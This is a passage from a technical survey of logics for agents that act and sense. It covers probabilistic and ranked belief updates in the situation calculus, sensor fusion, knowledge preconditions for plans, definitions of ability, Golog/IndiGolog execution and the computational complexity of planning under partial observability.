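The table continues the example. The robot's motor is as inexact as its sensor. A move is the right length with probability 1/2, and ends one unit too far forward or too far back with probability 1/4 each.

| What happens | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
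| Sensor shows 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor shows 11 again | 0 | 0 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor shows 11 a third time | 0 | 0 | 0.308 | 0.615 | 0.077 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot tries to move forward 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.308 | 0.404 | 0.192 | 0.019 |
| Robot tries to move back 1 | 0.019 | 0.115 | 0.274 | 0.327 | 0.202 | 0.058 | 0.005 |
| Sensor shows 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.243 | 0.579 | 0.179 | 0 | 0 |

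Three matching readings raise the robot's degree of belief that it is at 11 from 0.125 to 0.615. Moving forward and back, which ought to return it to where it was, lowers that figure to 0.327 and spreads its beliefs over seven positions. One more reading reverses most of that drop. A robot that keeps moving without sensing will eventually have little idea where it is.

An agent can have a degree of belief of zero in something without knowing that it is false. Suppose the designer adds a precondition that limits this sensor's error to at most 2. After a reading of 11, the robot knows that it is not at 8, because that would require an error of 3. It also has a degree of belief of zero in being at 9, because an error of 2 has a likelihood of zero. But it does not know that it is not at 9, because knowledge depends on the precondition, which allows an error of 2.

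The method also works for non-numeric fluents. Suppose that dropping a fragile object breaks it with probability 0.8. Bacchus and colleagues represent this with two actions that the agent cannot tell apart, one that breaks the object and one that does not. If the agent initially believes with probability 0.5 that the object is fragile, its degree of belief that the object is broken after the drop is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

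### When this is Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. For a sensor that shows x, it gives:

new belief in t = (old belief in t × probability of x if the value is t) / (the sum of the same product over every possible value)

Bacchus and colleagues prove that their theory gives exactly this result under two conditions. Sensing must change only the agent's beliefs, and the probability of a reading must depend only on the true value of the sensed fluent. The robot's position sensor meets both conditions, so the calculation for the reading of 11 was an application of Bayes' rule.

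Their example of a book in a dark room shows how an agent can draw a wrong conclusion when a sensor reading depends on more than the thing being sensed. A room may or may not contain a book, and its light may be on or off. The agent considers the four combinations equally likely. It looks for a book, which it can see only if the light is on, and sees one. If it conditions on "there is a book in the room", two equally likely combinations remain, one with the light on and one with it off, so the probability that the light is on is 1/2. This is wrong, because the agent could not have seen the book in the dark. It should instead condition on "the agent saw a book", which makes the probability 1.

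The weights give the correct answer without any special treatment. Seeing a book has likelihood 1 if there is a book and the light is on, and 0 in the other three combinations, so only the first combination keeps any weight. If the agent doesn't see a book, and its sensor can't distinguish a dark room from a lit room without a book, the other three combinations remain. The light is on in one of them, so the probability that it is on falls to 1/3. The mistake in this example is to apply Bayes' rule to the presence of a book, when the evidence is that the sensor detected one.

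Likelihoods can also depend on other features of the situation. Bacchus and colleagues describe a robot whose movement errors have a standard deviation of 2.4 on a slippery floor and 0.5 elsewhere. If the robot tries to move 1 unit and its sensor then indicates that it moved 5, the situations with a slippery floor gain weight. The robot thus learns something about the floor without a sensor for slipperiness.

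Ordinary actions require a different calculation, because they change the value in question. The belief that the robot is at t after a move adds up all the ways it could have arrived there:

new belief in t = the sum, over every distance y, of (probability of moving y) × (old belief in t − y)

If the move is exact, this just shifts every degree of belief by the same distance.

When the errors and the initial beliefs follow normal distributions, both calculations become simple. The agent's beliefs remain normal after every move and reading, so they are fully described by their mean and their variance, which measures their spread. A move adds the variance of its error to the variance of the beliefs. If the beliefs have variance v and the sensor's error has variance w, a reading reduces the variance of the beliefs to vw/(v + w). For example, if both variances start at 4, the variance of the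 beliefs is 2 after one reading, 4/3 after two and 1 after three. Engineers call this method of tracking a changing quantity Kalman filtering, and Bacchus and colleagues obtain it as a special case of their theory.

### Continuous values and unknown starting probabilities

Because the theory adds up the weights of separate situations, it cannot strictly represent a normal distribution. On a continuous scale every exact value has probability zero, so the weights would add up to zero. Bacchus and colleagues avoid this problem by rounding values. A reading of 3.1, for example, stands for the range from 3.05 to 3.15, and its likelihood is the probability of that range.

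*Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems* (Belle and Levesque, 2018) removed this restriction by integrating over the possible values of the fluents. It compares two robots that do not know how far they are from a wall. The first considers the ten whole numbers from 2 to 11 equally likely, so its degree of belief that the distance is less than 9 is the sum of seven weights of 0.1, or 0.7. The second considers every real number between 2 and 12 equally likely. Its degree of belief should also be 0.7, but calculating it requires an integral instead of a sum.

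Belle and Levesque's theory also covers mixtures of discrete and continuous distributions, which arise easily in practice. Suppose the second robot drives 4 units towards the wall but stops if it reaches the wall sooner. Its distance from the wall is then exactly zero with probability 0.2, and the remaining 0.8 is spread evenly over distances between 0 and 8.

McCarthy and Hayes raised the more basic objection that nobody may know the initial probabilities. Standard methods such as Kalman filtering need a complete initial distribution, but Belle and Levesque point out that the logical theory does not. Its axioms may constrain the initial weights only loosely. One distribution or many may satisfy these constraints, and whatever follows from the axioms holds for all of them.

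Suppose a designer will say only that the probability of a door being closed is between 0.2 and 0.5. The robot has a sensor that is right nine times in ten, and the sensor indicates that the door is closed. Bayes' rule turns 0.2 into about 0.69 and 0.5 into 0.9, so the theory implies that the robot's new degree of belief is between 0.69 and 0.9. The designer still has to commit to a starting range narrower than 0 to 1, because if the starting probability may be anything from 0 to 1, so may the probability after any number of readings from this sensor.

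Lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest probabilities that fit the available information. They distinguish the two robots that a single number could not. The robot that saw the coin toss has a lower and an upper probability of 1/2, while the robot that knows nothing about the door has 0 and 1. *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (2026) presents a logic that can express such bounds for uncertainty about both facts and the outcomes of actions, as well as the probability that an agent knows something. If each state in a model leads to only finitely many others, deciding whether a formula of this logic is always true is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. For several restricted versions of the language, it can be decided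 in polynomial time.

In *A Framework for Belief-based Programs and Their Verification*, Liu and Lakemeyer (2025) study programs in which every action and sensor reading may be inexact and every test refers to the agent's degrees of belief. Such a program might tell a robot to keep moving or sensing until it is certain that it has reached the coffee machine. Before using the program, its designer would want to know how likely the robot is to ever become certain. Liu and Lakemeyer provide a logic for stating such questions and investigate when an algorithm can always answer them and when no algorithm can.

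A designer who has no probabilities can still model uncertain outcomes as choices made by the environment. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2025) uses a version of the situation calculus that Giuseppe De Giacomo and Yves Lespérance introduced in 2021. The agent picks an action, the environment picks a reaction, and the two together determine a single result. In the paper's example, a robot that enters a risky location may or may not become vulnerable, and it can communicate only if it has not. The designer can then check whether a condition will hold after every possible series of reactions or only after some. The robot will reach the location whatever the reaction, but it will be able to communicate afterwards only under some reactions.

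### A reading that contradicts what the agent believes

An agent may also start with a false belief. Suppose a robot is sure that a door is closed when it is open, so the door is closed in every situation the robot considers possible. If the robot then looks at the door with a perfect sensor, Scherl and Levesque's axiom removes all of these situations, because each would have given a different reading from the real one.

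The robot then considers no situation possible. It believes whatever is true in every situation it considers possible. Since there is no such situation in which a statement could be false, it believes every statement, including both that the door is open and that it is closed. No later action can fix this, because the axiom builds each new set of possible situations from the previous set, which is empty.

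Probabilities do not prevent this by themselves. If the agent gives the truth a weight of zero, multiplying by a likelihood leaves it at zero. The robot on the line would have this problem if its sensor showed 8 and then, with no movement in between, 12. The first reading leaves weight only on positions 8 and 9, and the second has likelihood zero in both. The total weight is then zero, so the degree of belief in anything is 0 divided by 0. A designer can avoid this by giving every reading a nonzero likelihood in every situation, as a normal distribution does, and every real possibility a nonzero weight.

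In *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues offer a remedy that needs no probabilities. They give each initial situation a rank, a whole number from 0 upwards, with lower ranks for more plausible situations. The agent believes φ if φ is true in all the most plausible situations among those it has not ruled out. Readings still rule out situations as before. If a reading rules out all the situations of rank 0, the agent falls back on the next most plausible ones, and its beliefs change without becoming contradictory.

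Their example has two rooms, each with a light. The agent is in fact in room 2, and both lights are on. The agent's view is different:

- In the situations of rank 0, it is in room 1 and the light there is off.
- In those of rank 1, it is in room 1 and the light there is on.
- In those of rank 2, it is in room 2 and the light there is on. The light in room 1 is on in some of these situations and off in others.

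Its light sensor detects whether the light is on in whichever room it is in. Another sensor detects whether it is in room 1.

| What the agent does | Reading | Lowest rank left | Where it believes it is | What it believes about the light in room 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | none | 0 | room 1 | off |
| senses the light | on | 1 | room 1 | on |
| senses whether it is in room 1 | no | 2 | room 2 | no opinion |
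| goes to the other room | none | 2 | room 1 | no opinion |
| senses the light | on | 2 | room 1 | on |

The first reading comes from the light in room 2, but the agent takes it to be about room 1, so it forms a true belief about the light in room 1 for a bad reason. The agent gives up that belief when it discovers which room it is in, and later regains the belief on proper evidence.

Because situations include their histories, the agent also has beliefs about its past beliefs. After the third row, it believes that it was in room 2 all along and was wrong to think otherwise. After the fourth row, it believes that it is in room 1, but it does not think its earlier belief about being in room 2 was mistaken, because it knows that it has moved. The theory thus distinguishes what researchers on belief change call revision, when the agent learns that it was wrong, from update, when the world has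 changed.

The ranks in this theory never change, but it can still handle some cases that seem to require a new ranking. Shapiro and colleagues discuss someone who thinks that the cat at home is most probably asleep, but that it would most probably be awake after a telephone call to the house. They show that the ranking can stay fixed if the theory includes a fluent for whether the telephone's ringer is loud. In the most plausible situations, the cat is asleep and the ringer is loud, so the call wakes the cat. If the caller first finds out that the ringer is set low, the caller will expect the cat to sleep through the call.

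They also tried letting readings alter the ranks, but this caused problems with agents' beliefs about their own beliefs. Under one such scheme, an agent believed that a light was off and also that after checking, it would believe the light was on.

The remedy works only if the reading fits at least one situation that the agent considers possible, however implausible. The theory therefore falls short of the best-known account of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. Their account requires beliefs to stay consistent after the agent learns anything that is not itself contradictory. Shapiro and colleagues reply that a designer can meet this requirement by including enough situations at the start. They also assume that sensors are accurate, so an agent that has ruled out a situation never has reason to reconsider it.

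### Ranking what can go wrong

*An Account of Intensional and Extensional Actions, and its Application to Belief* (Claßen and Delgrande, 2021) extends the ranking from situations to the outcomes of actions. As in the probabilistic theory, the agent controls some aspects of an action and nature controls the rest. The designer ranks nature's choices. In a coin flip, heads and tails both have rank 0, a failed flip that leaves the coin in the hand has rank 1, and a coin that lands on its side has rank 2. If a robot means to push switch i in a row of switches, pushing switch j instead has rank |i − j|, so closer misses are more plausible.

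The rank of a new situation is the rank of the old situation plus the rank of what happened there. Adding ranks corresponds to multiplying a weight by a likelihood. If each error has a small probability ε, n independent errors have a probability of about εⁿ, and the rank is the exponent n.

Claßen and Delgrande apply this to a light sensor that is usually right but occasionally shows "on" or "off" regardless of the light. A correct reading has rank 0 and an error has rank 1. The agent starts with no opinion, and the sensor shows "off", then "on", then "on" again.

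| Readings so far | Fewest errors if the light is on | Fewest errors if the light is off | What the agent believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | 1 | 0 | the light is off |
| off, on | 1 | 1 | no opinion |
| off, on, on | 1 | 2 | the light is on |

After the third reading, the agent believes that the light is on and that the first reading was an error. In the theory of Shapiro and colleagues, the first reading would have permanently removed every situation in which the light was on, and the second would have removed the rest. In Claßen and Delgrande's theory, those situations only move down the ranking. They prove that their theory gives the same beliefs as the earlier one if nothing can go wrong.

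Like Vaezian, they let an agent attempt an impossible action without concluding that it was possible. Each effect axiom applies only if the action's precondition holds, so attempting an impossible action changes nothing.

All the errors in this theory are momentary. A sensor that is stuck on "on" will make the agent surer with every reading that the light is on, because if the light were off, each reading would need another separate error. The same would happen in a probabilistic theory that treated the readings as independent. Claßen and Delgrande leave lasting faults to future work. In the theory of Bacchus and colleagues, the designer can make the likelihood of a reading depend on earlier ones, because a situation records everything that has happened.

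### Storing readings before believing them

Both approaches need some description of how the sensors fail. *Sensor Fusion in the Epistemic Situation Calculus* (Schwering, Niemueller and colleagues, 2015) considers a robot for which nobody has such a description. The robot looks for objects on a table that holds a mug, a coffee pot and a box of sugar. From the long side of the table, the pot hides the sugar, and the vision system classifies the mug as a cup because the handle is out of view. From the short side, the system sees all three objects and recognises the mug. The two classifications conflict because an object cannot be both a mug and a cup.

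In their logic, when the robot looks, it stores the result without changing its beliefs. A separate action, "fuse", later combines the stored results by a rule the designer wrote. In the table example, the rule counts an object as on the table if the robot saw it there in either of its last two views. "Mug" overrides "cup", because the robot is more likely to miss a handle than to see one that isn't there. If the robot looks from the long side and fuses, it believes that the mug is a cup. It can then go to the short side, look again, cancel the earlier fusion with the action "forget", and fuse both views. After that, it correctly believes that the object is a mug.

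The rule for fusing readings can be chosen to suit the sensor. In another example, a robot distrusts its distance sensor, which first places a wall between 4 and 7 units away and then between 3 and 6. If the robot trusted both readings, it would conclude that the distance is between 4 and 6. Its rule instead accepts any distance that at least one reading allows, so it concludes only that the distance is between 3 and 7. If the robot moves 1 unit closer before fusing the readings, the logic adjusts them for the move, and the robot concludes that the distance is between 2 and 6.

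Another action, "close", makes the robot assume it has seen everything on the table. If it does this after looking only from the long side, it wrongly believes there is no sugar, though it can later forget this assumption too.

Schwering and colleagues admit that their approach could be said to postpone the problem, because somebody must still decide when the robot should fuse, close or forget, and they have no general rule for this. Their robot also ignores the vision system's confidence in each classification. The approach is best seen as a disciplined way to write down the rules of thumb that programmers already use, so that one can prove what a robot using them will believe.

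### Ranks or probabilities

Suppose a machine has 20 parts, and each part independently has a 5 per cent chance of being faulty. The probability that they all work is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so there is probably at least one fault. But an agent that uses ranks, with rank 1 for each fault, believes there is none, because the situation without faults is the most plausible single one. Ranks cannot represent many small risks adding up to a large one. An agent that uses only ranks also cannot distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, or compare how well actions turn out on average, as the robot had to do when it chose between looking at a door and forcing it.

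The same machine also causes difficulty for an agent that has to decide what to believe from probabilities. Suppose it believes whatever has a probability of at least 0.9. It then believes of each part that it works, but does not believe that they all work. It therefore cannot safely combine its beliefs as premises in a proof. Beliefs that come from ranks can always be combined, because they are all true in the same set of situations.

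Wang (2026), in *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic*, examines when an agent is confident enough to settle on one value of an unknown quantity. An attacker trying to discover someone's illness might give three candidates probabilities of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15, and so settle on the first, though it may be wrong. If the probabilities were 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21, no candidate would stand out. Wang's logic therefore requires a threshold above 1/2, which two different values cannot both reach. The logic does not include actions or sensing, so it describes the agent's confidence at a single moment.

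The choice between ranks and probabilities depends largely on what the designer knows. If tests have shown how often a sensor errs and by how much, probabilities let the agent use those figures to weigh its evidence better. If the designer knows only that a gripper normally works and occasionally drops things, a rank expresses that without false precision. Claßen and Delgrande suggest combining the two by using probabilities within each rank. A coin would then normally land heads or tails with equal probability, and only exceptionally land on its side.

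## When does an agent know enough to carry out a plan?

Someone standing in front of a safe may know that dialling its combination opens it, and be physically able to dial it, but still be unable to carry out the plan "dial the combination" because they do not know the combination. Knowing it is a knowledge precondition of the plan, of the kind Moore had in mind.

### Knowing that there is a combination

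The person at the safe does know that it has a combination:

Knows(there is some c such that combination = c, s)

This is true because the safe has a combination in every situation the person considers possible. It may be 12-40-7 in one of them and 31-5-22 in another. To dial it, the person needs something stronger:

There is some c such that Knows(combination = c, s)

Here the same c must be the combination in every situation the person considers possible. The two formulas differ only in where "there is some c" appears. If only the weaker one is true, "dial the combination" describes different hand movements in different situations, and the person cannot tell which to make. *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus* (Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues, 2000) includes an action of reading the combination. By the axiom for sensing, the person then considers possible only situations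 in which the safe has its actual combination, so the stronger formula becomes true.

What an agent must know depends on the plan as well as the goal. A lock that takes three numbers from 0 to 99 has a million possible combinations. An agent with unlimited time and attempts could open it by dialing them all in order, without knowing which one is right.

### Levesque's definition of a plan

By the mid-1990s, several computer programs could generate plans with branches, but nobody had stated clearly what these programs were looking for. Levesque (1996), in *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?*, proposed that a plan is a program that the robot knows at the outset will lead to a situation where the goal holds. Belle (2018), in *On Plans With Loops and Noise*, writes the condition as follows:

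For every situation s that the agent considers possible in the initial situation S₀, written K(s, S₀), running the plan from s ends in some situation s′ where the goal is true.

The robot must also be able to evaluate each test in the program when it reaches that test. Levesque ensured this by restricting the programming language. As Lespérance and colleagues explain, a program in this language can branch only on the result of the sensing action immediately before the branch, so the robot can run it without reasoning about fluents or remembering earlier readings. Even so, Lin and Levesque proved in *What robots can do* that if a robot can effectively achieve a goal, some program in a simple language of this kind achieves it.

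Levesque's airport example shows the definition at work. An agent at home wants to board a flight that is at gate A or gate B, and it does not know which. De Giacomo, Lesperance and colleagues (2003), in *On the Semantics of Deliberation in IndiGolog*, give axioms for this example. The agent can check the departures anywhere except at home, and can board only at the gate where the plane is. Their plan is:

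1. Go to the airport.
2. Check the departures.
3. If the flight is at gate A, go to gate A and board. Otherwise, go to gate B and board.

The agent initially considers two situations possible, one for each gate. In either situation, the plan ends with the agent on the plane. At home the agent does not know which gate it will go to, but it knows it will find out before it has to choose.

Suppose someone deletes step 2. The program still ends with the agent on the plane from both situations, because the test in step 3 picks the correct gate. But the agent will get to the airport and be unable to evaluate the test. Levesque's restricted language doesn't allow this faulty program, because the test does not follow a sensing action. Without step 2, the language allows only a fixed sequence, such as going to gate A and boarding, which fails if the flight is at gate B.

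A redundant check does no harm if the agent can always perform it and it changes nothing else. If the agent checks the departures twice at the airport, the second result agrees with the first in both situations. The agent will never reach a branch for the case where the results disagree, so the contents of that branch don't matter. An extra check at home would make the plan incorrect, because the agent cannot perform it there.

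### Plans that need a loop

The airport plan always takes four actions, but plans for other goals have no fixed limit on the number of actions, as in Levesque's omelette example. A cook has two bowls and a large supply of eggs, some of them bad, and wants three good eggs and no bad ones in one of the bowls. The cook can inspect a bowl for a bad egg. Breaking a bad egg into the omelette bowl would spoil any good ones there, so the cook breaks each egg into the other bowl and inspects it, then throws it away if it is bad or adds it to the omelette if it is good.

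If there are five eggs and the cook knows that at least three are good, a plan with branches but no loop is enough. A cook who inspects each egg could get ten different sequences of results up to the third good egg, and the plan can have a branch for each. If the cook knows only that the supply contains at least three good eggs, they might come after 10 bad ones or after 1,000, so any plan that stops after a fixed number of eggs may stop too soon. The plan then needs a loop in which the cook breaks and inspects eggs until three good ones have been found. The cook must also know that there are enough good eggs, since otherwise the loop might never end.

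### When an agent is able to reach a goal

Lespérance and colleagues define what it means for an agent to be able to reach a goal, whatever language its plans are written in. In their main example, there is treasure behind one of two doors and a monster behind the other. One of the two plans, "go through door 1" or "go through door 2", would get the agent to the treasure, but the agent does not know which.

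Their definition uses an action selection function, σ, which assigns an action to every situation. It has two parts:

CanGet(φ, σ, s) is true if and only if following σ from s leads to a situation where the agent knows φ, and at every step on the way the agent knows which action σ prescribes.

Can(φ, s) is true if and only if there is some σ such that the agent knows in s that CanGet(φ, σ) is true.

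Suppose the agent will see what is behind a door once it has gone through. The function "go through door 1, then look" always prescribes a definite action, but the agent does not know that it leads to the treasure. The function "go through the door with the treasure, then look" leads there in both situations, but the agent does not know which action it prescribes. Can is therefore false because, as with the safe, the agent knows that some function would work, but there is no function that it knows would work. If one of the doors has a window, the agent can look through it first and then choose a door based on what it sees. It knows in advance that this will work, so Can is true.

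The definition also covers goals that require a loop. Suppose an agent wants to cut down a tree. It knows that a finite number of chops will do this, but it knows no upper limit on the number. It can look to see whether the tree is down. Let σ prescribe a chop if the agent has just looked and a look otherwise. The agent always knows what it has just done, so it knows what σ prescribes. In every situation the agent considers possible, following σ eventually brings the tree down, and the agent then sees that it is down, so Can is true. If the agent cannot look, Can is false, because the agent will never know that the tree is down.

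Defining ability by counting steps excludes some goals that an agent can reach, though it may seem simpler. Under this definition, an agent can reach a goal in 0 steps if it knows that the goal already holds, and in at most k steps if there is an action after which it knows it can reach the goal in at most k − 1. This correctly implies that the agent can reach the treasure in two steps if there is a window. But it also implies that the agent can't fell the tree, because for any particular number of chops, the agent considers it possible that the tree needs more. In fact, the agent can fell the tree because it knows that some number of chops is enough. Unlike the person at the safe, it doesn't need to know which number, because σ never refers to it.

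### Who does the thinking

An agent often has to follow instructions that somebody else wrote, and these may leave some choices open. Whether it knows how to follow them depends on how far it can look ahead. Lespérance and colleagues compare a "dumb" executor, which makes these choices arbitrarily, with a "smart" one, which looks ahead. The dumb executor knows how to execute a program only if it would succeed whatever it chose. The smart one knows how if there is some way of making the choices that it knows it can carry through to the end.

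| Instructions to the treasure hunter | Does a dumb agent know how? | Does a smart agent know how? |
|---|---|---|
| If the treasure is behind door 1, go through door 1; otherwise go through door 2 | no | no |
| Go through either door, so that you end up at the treasure | no | no |
| Look through the window; if the treasure is behind door 1, go through door 1; otherwise go through door 2 | yes | yes |
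| Look through the window; pick a door and go through it, so that you end up at the treasure | no | yes |

An agent may also be able to execute a program without knowing that it can. Suppose a program requires the agent to check whether a light is on and to wait for ever if it is off. If the light is on, the agent will check, see this and finish. Beforehand, though, it cannot rule out waiting for ever. The definition for smart agents therefore requires that the agent know it will be able to finish.

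A smart agent can use the same program for every goal: "until you know that the goal holds, pick an action and do it". Lespérance and colleagues prove that an agent can reach a goal if and only if it knows how to execute this program smartly. The program is knowledge-based, meaning that it tests what the agent knows, and such programs can be much more compact than plans that branch on sensor readings. If any program that a smart agent knows how to execute counts as a plan, planning becomes trivial and the agent has to work out all its actions during execution, so a useful plan has to leave it less to work out.

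The Golog family of programming languages lets a programmer decide how to divide this work. A Golog program consists of actions, tests and open choices, and an interpreter uses situation-calculus axioms to find a sequence of actions that carries it out. Golog and its successor ConGolog, which adds concurrency, were designed for offline execution. The interpreter finds the whole sequence before the agent acts, so it has no sensor readings to use. IndiGolog works online. The agent performs an action, adds the sensor reading to what it knows and continues with the rest of the program.

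An agent that executes its program online can learn as it acts, but it cannot undo an action that turns out badly. IndiGolog therefore has a search operator, which the programmer puts around any part of a program that requires looking ahead. In the airport example, the programmer can write out the whole plan, or put the search operator around "get on the flight" and let the agent find a plan. The programmer can also do something in between, such as telling the agent to get to the airport, find out the gate, and then board.

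De Giacomo and colleagues found a flaw in the original search operator. It allowed an action if the axioms implied that some sequence of further steps would complete the program, but did not check that the agent would know which sequence. Their example is this program, in which | separates two alternatives:

(a; if φ then b else c) | d

All four actions are always possible, and the agent will not know whether φ is true after doing a. The search operator allowed the agent to start with a, because either b or c would then complete the program. But the agent would not know which to do and would be stuck, whereas d would have completed the program immediately. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore require the search to produce an "epistemically feasible" program, one for which the agent always knows its next step from its initial knowledge and what it has sensed since.

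Offline interpreters can make a similar mistake. Baier and McIlraith, in *On planning with programs that sense*, point out that Golog's standard rules count "if φ then a else b" as executable even if the agent does not know whether φ is true. They replace truth in these rules with knowledge, so the agent must know φ or know ¬φ to continue. The two sets of rules give the same results for any program the agent knows how to execute.

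Baier and McIlraith wanted planners to use whole programs, such as web services, as if they were single actions. To do so, a planner must know both what a program changes and what an agent learns by running it. In one of their examples, an agent sprays an object with paint, looks at it, and paints it with a brush if it is not well painted. The object always ends up well painted. If the agent knew beforehand that the object was not well painted, the agent also learns whether the sprayer works.

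### Looking ahead one reading at a time

An agent can check in advance whether it knows how to execute a program in a seemingly natural way, by imagining the execution. It starts with a knowledge base, a collection of sentences describing what it knows. Before it imagines taking each action, it requires the knowledge base to imply that the action is possible and is the program's next step. It then imagines a separate branch for each sensor reading consistent with the knowledge base, adds the reading to the knowledge base in that branch, and continues. If the program is complete at the end of every branch, the agent concludes that it knows how to execute it. In the airport example, checking the departures produces two branches, and each ends after two more actions.

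Sardiña, De Giacomo and colleagues show in *On Ability to Autonomously Execute Agent Programs with Sensing* that this method can give the wrong answer. In their counterexample, the program for cutting down the tree is "while the tree is not down, chop and then look". The agent again knows that the number of chops needed is finite, but doesn't know an upper limit.

After the first chop, the agent must allow for seeing that the tree is still up, since the tree may need two or more chops. The same is true after any number of chops, so one branch of the search goes on for ever. The agent therefore does not know how to cut down the tree, according to this method.

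No possible tree corresponds to that endless branch, because every tree the agent considers possible falls eventually. But any finite number of "still up" readings is consistent with what the agent knows. The method checks consistency separately at each step, so it in effect replaces the tree with a thicker one whenever it is about to fall.

Sardiña and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Whenever an agent knows how to execute a program by the method's standard, a plan without loops can do the same job, so the number of steps has a limit that can be stated in advance. The method therefore rejects every program without such a limit, including the cook's loop when nobody knows how many bad eggs there are.

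Their remedy is to keep the same tree throughout, by generating all the readings from one complete way the world could be that is consistent with everything the agent knows. The agent must still choose its steps from what its knowledge base implies, because it does not know which world it is in. It knows how to execute the program if the program ends in every such world. A tree may need 7 chops or 7,000, and no limit covers all trees, but the program ends for each of them, so the agent knows how to execute it.

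This definition works for programs that leave no choices open, but it is too weak for others. Take the program "open door 1 and look, or open door 2 and look, so that you end up at the treasure". Whichever door the treasure is behind, choosing that door completes the program. A successful choice therefore exists in every possible world, so the definition implies that the agent knows how to find the treasure, even though it doesn't know which door to open. Sardiña and colleagues therefore require a single program without open choices that the agent knows how to execute and that completes the original program in every possible world. They use this requirement to give IndiGolog's search operator a new meaning.

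The counterexample depends on infinitely many possibilities. If an agent considers only finitely many initial states possible and its actions have definite effects, a program that ends from each of those states never takes more steps than the longest of those runs. A planner that looks for loop-free plans in such a problem therefore loses nothing by checking readings one at a time. De Giacomo, Lespérance, Levesque and Sardiña accept in *On Deliberation under Incomplete Information*, an earlier version of the argument, that this method may be "perfectly fine" for implementing lookahead, but they object to it as a definition of what lookahead should find.

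All these definitions assume accurate sensors and actions with definite effects. Levesque ended his 1996 paper by noting that it was still unclear how to define planning for a robot with a noisy sensor. Belle addresses this question using the theory of Bacchus and colleagues, in which an agent that tries to cut 1 unit from a tree may cut slightly more or less. The program can still be a simple loop, but the definition of what it achieves must allow for every amount each chop might remove. A noisy sensor may also indicate that the tree is down while it is still standing, so an agent that stops at the first such reading may stop too early. One therefore has to ask both whether the tree is down when the program ends and how strongly the agent believes it is.

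## How hard is it to decide whether a plan exists?

Suppose a button opens a door if it is closed and closes it if it is open, and a robot can press the button but cannot see the door and doesn't know whether it started open. No plan guarantees that the door ends up open, because an odd number of presses fails if it started open and an even number fails if it started closed. A planning program has to decide whether a plan exists for any problem it is given, usually without such a simple argument. The time and memory this takes depend mainly on what the agent can observe and how predictable its actions are.

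### Defining the problems

Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, describes a planning problem by five components, written here as ⟨F, I, A, G, V⟩:

- F is a finite set of fluents, each true or false.
- I is a formula that is true in exactly the states where the agent might start.
- A is a finite set of actions, each with a precondition and effects. The effects may depend on the state, and an action may have several possible outcomes.
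- G is a formula for the goal.
- V is the set of fluents that the agent can observe at every step.

A sensing action, such as looking at a door, fits this format after a small translation. A plan may branch only on fluents in V. It solves the problem if it can still reach the goal from every point in every execution. "Toss a die until it shows six" qualifies, because a six is always possible. If every outcome of every action has some positive probability, such a plan reaches the goal with probability 1.

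Classical planning has one initial state and actions with definite effects. In fully observable planning, actions may have several outcomes, but the agent sees every fluent, so V = F. In conformant planning V is empty, and in contingent planning V can be any set of fluents. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists, as a function of the length of the problem's description.

| Problem | Difficulty | What the class allows a computer |
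|---|---|---|
| Classical | PSPACE-complete | memory that grows polynomially |
| Fully observable, several outcomes | EXP-complete | time that grows exponentially |
| Conformant | EXPSPACE-complete | memory that grows exponentially |
| Contingent | 2-EXP-complete | time that grows doubly exponentially, like 2^(2ⁿ) |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it quickly. Bylander proved the classical result in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994). Michael Littman proved the result for fully observable planning in 1997. Haslum and Jonsson proved the result for conformant planning in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, and Rintanen proved the remaining result in the table. The last three problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, because EXP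 is known to contain problems that no such algorithm can solve. Almost everyone expects the same to be true of classical planning, but no one has proved it.

### Sets of states and alternating choices

Classical planning is a search for a path through the 2ⁿ states that n fluents allow. The path may be extremely long, but a program can find out whether one exists without storing it. Bylander's method picks a possible halfway state and checks whether the agent can get from the start to that state in half the steps, and from there to the goal in the other half. It checks each half in the same way, and tries another halfway state if either check fails. With 20 fluents there are about a million states, so a plan may need about a million steps, but halving a million 20 times leaves a single step. The program therefore has to remember only about 20 states at once, though it may run for an extremely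 long time.

An agent that observes nothing has to plan with knowledge states, which are sets of possible states, and n fluents give 2^(2ⁿ) such sets. Haslum and Jonsson point out that an action turns each set into exactly one other set, even if its outcome is uncertain, so a conformant plan is a path through the sets. A shortest plan never visits the same set twice, so it has at most 2^(2ⁿ) steps. The halving method still works, but storing one set can take 2ⁿ bits, one for each state, so the memory requirement rises from polynomial to exponential.

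Branching makes planning harder in a different way. When an action has several outcomes and the agent can see which one occurred, planning resembles a game against an opponent who picks the outcomes. The planner must determine whether there is an action such that, for every outcome, there is a further action, and so on until the goal is reached. This switching between "there is" and "for every" is called alternation. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved in 1981 that an alternating machine can solve exactly the problems in EXP with polynomial memory, and exactly those in 2-EXP with exponential memory. Fully observable planning is such a game played on states, while contingent planning is played on sets of states and so has both difficulties.

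Rintanen also worked out how hard the problem is when every action has a definite effect and only the starting state is uncertain, as in Levesque's airport example.

| What the agent observes | Definite effects, several initial states | Several possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| everything | PSPACE | EXP |
| nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| some fluents | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

Definite effects make contingent planning easier because observations only divide up the initial possibilities. If the agent starts with 1,024 possible states, the knowledge states across all branches of its plan contain at most 1,024 states in total. A program can track these in exponential memory. Conformant planning gets no easier, since an uncertain starting state alone makes it hard.

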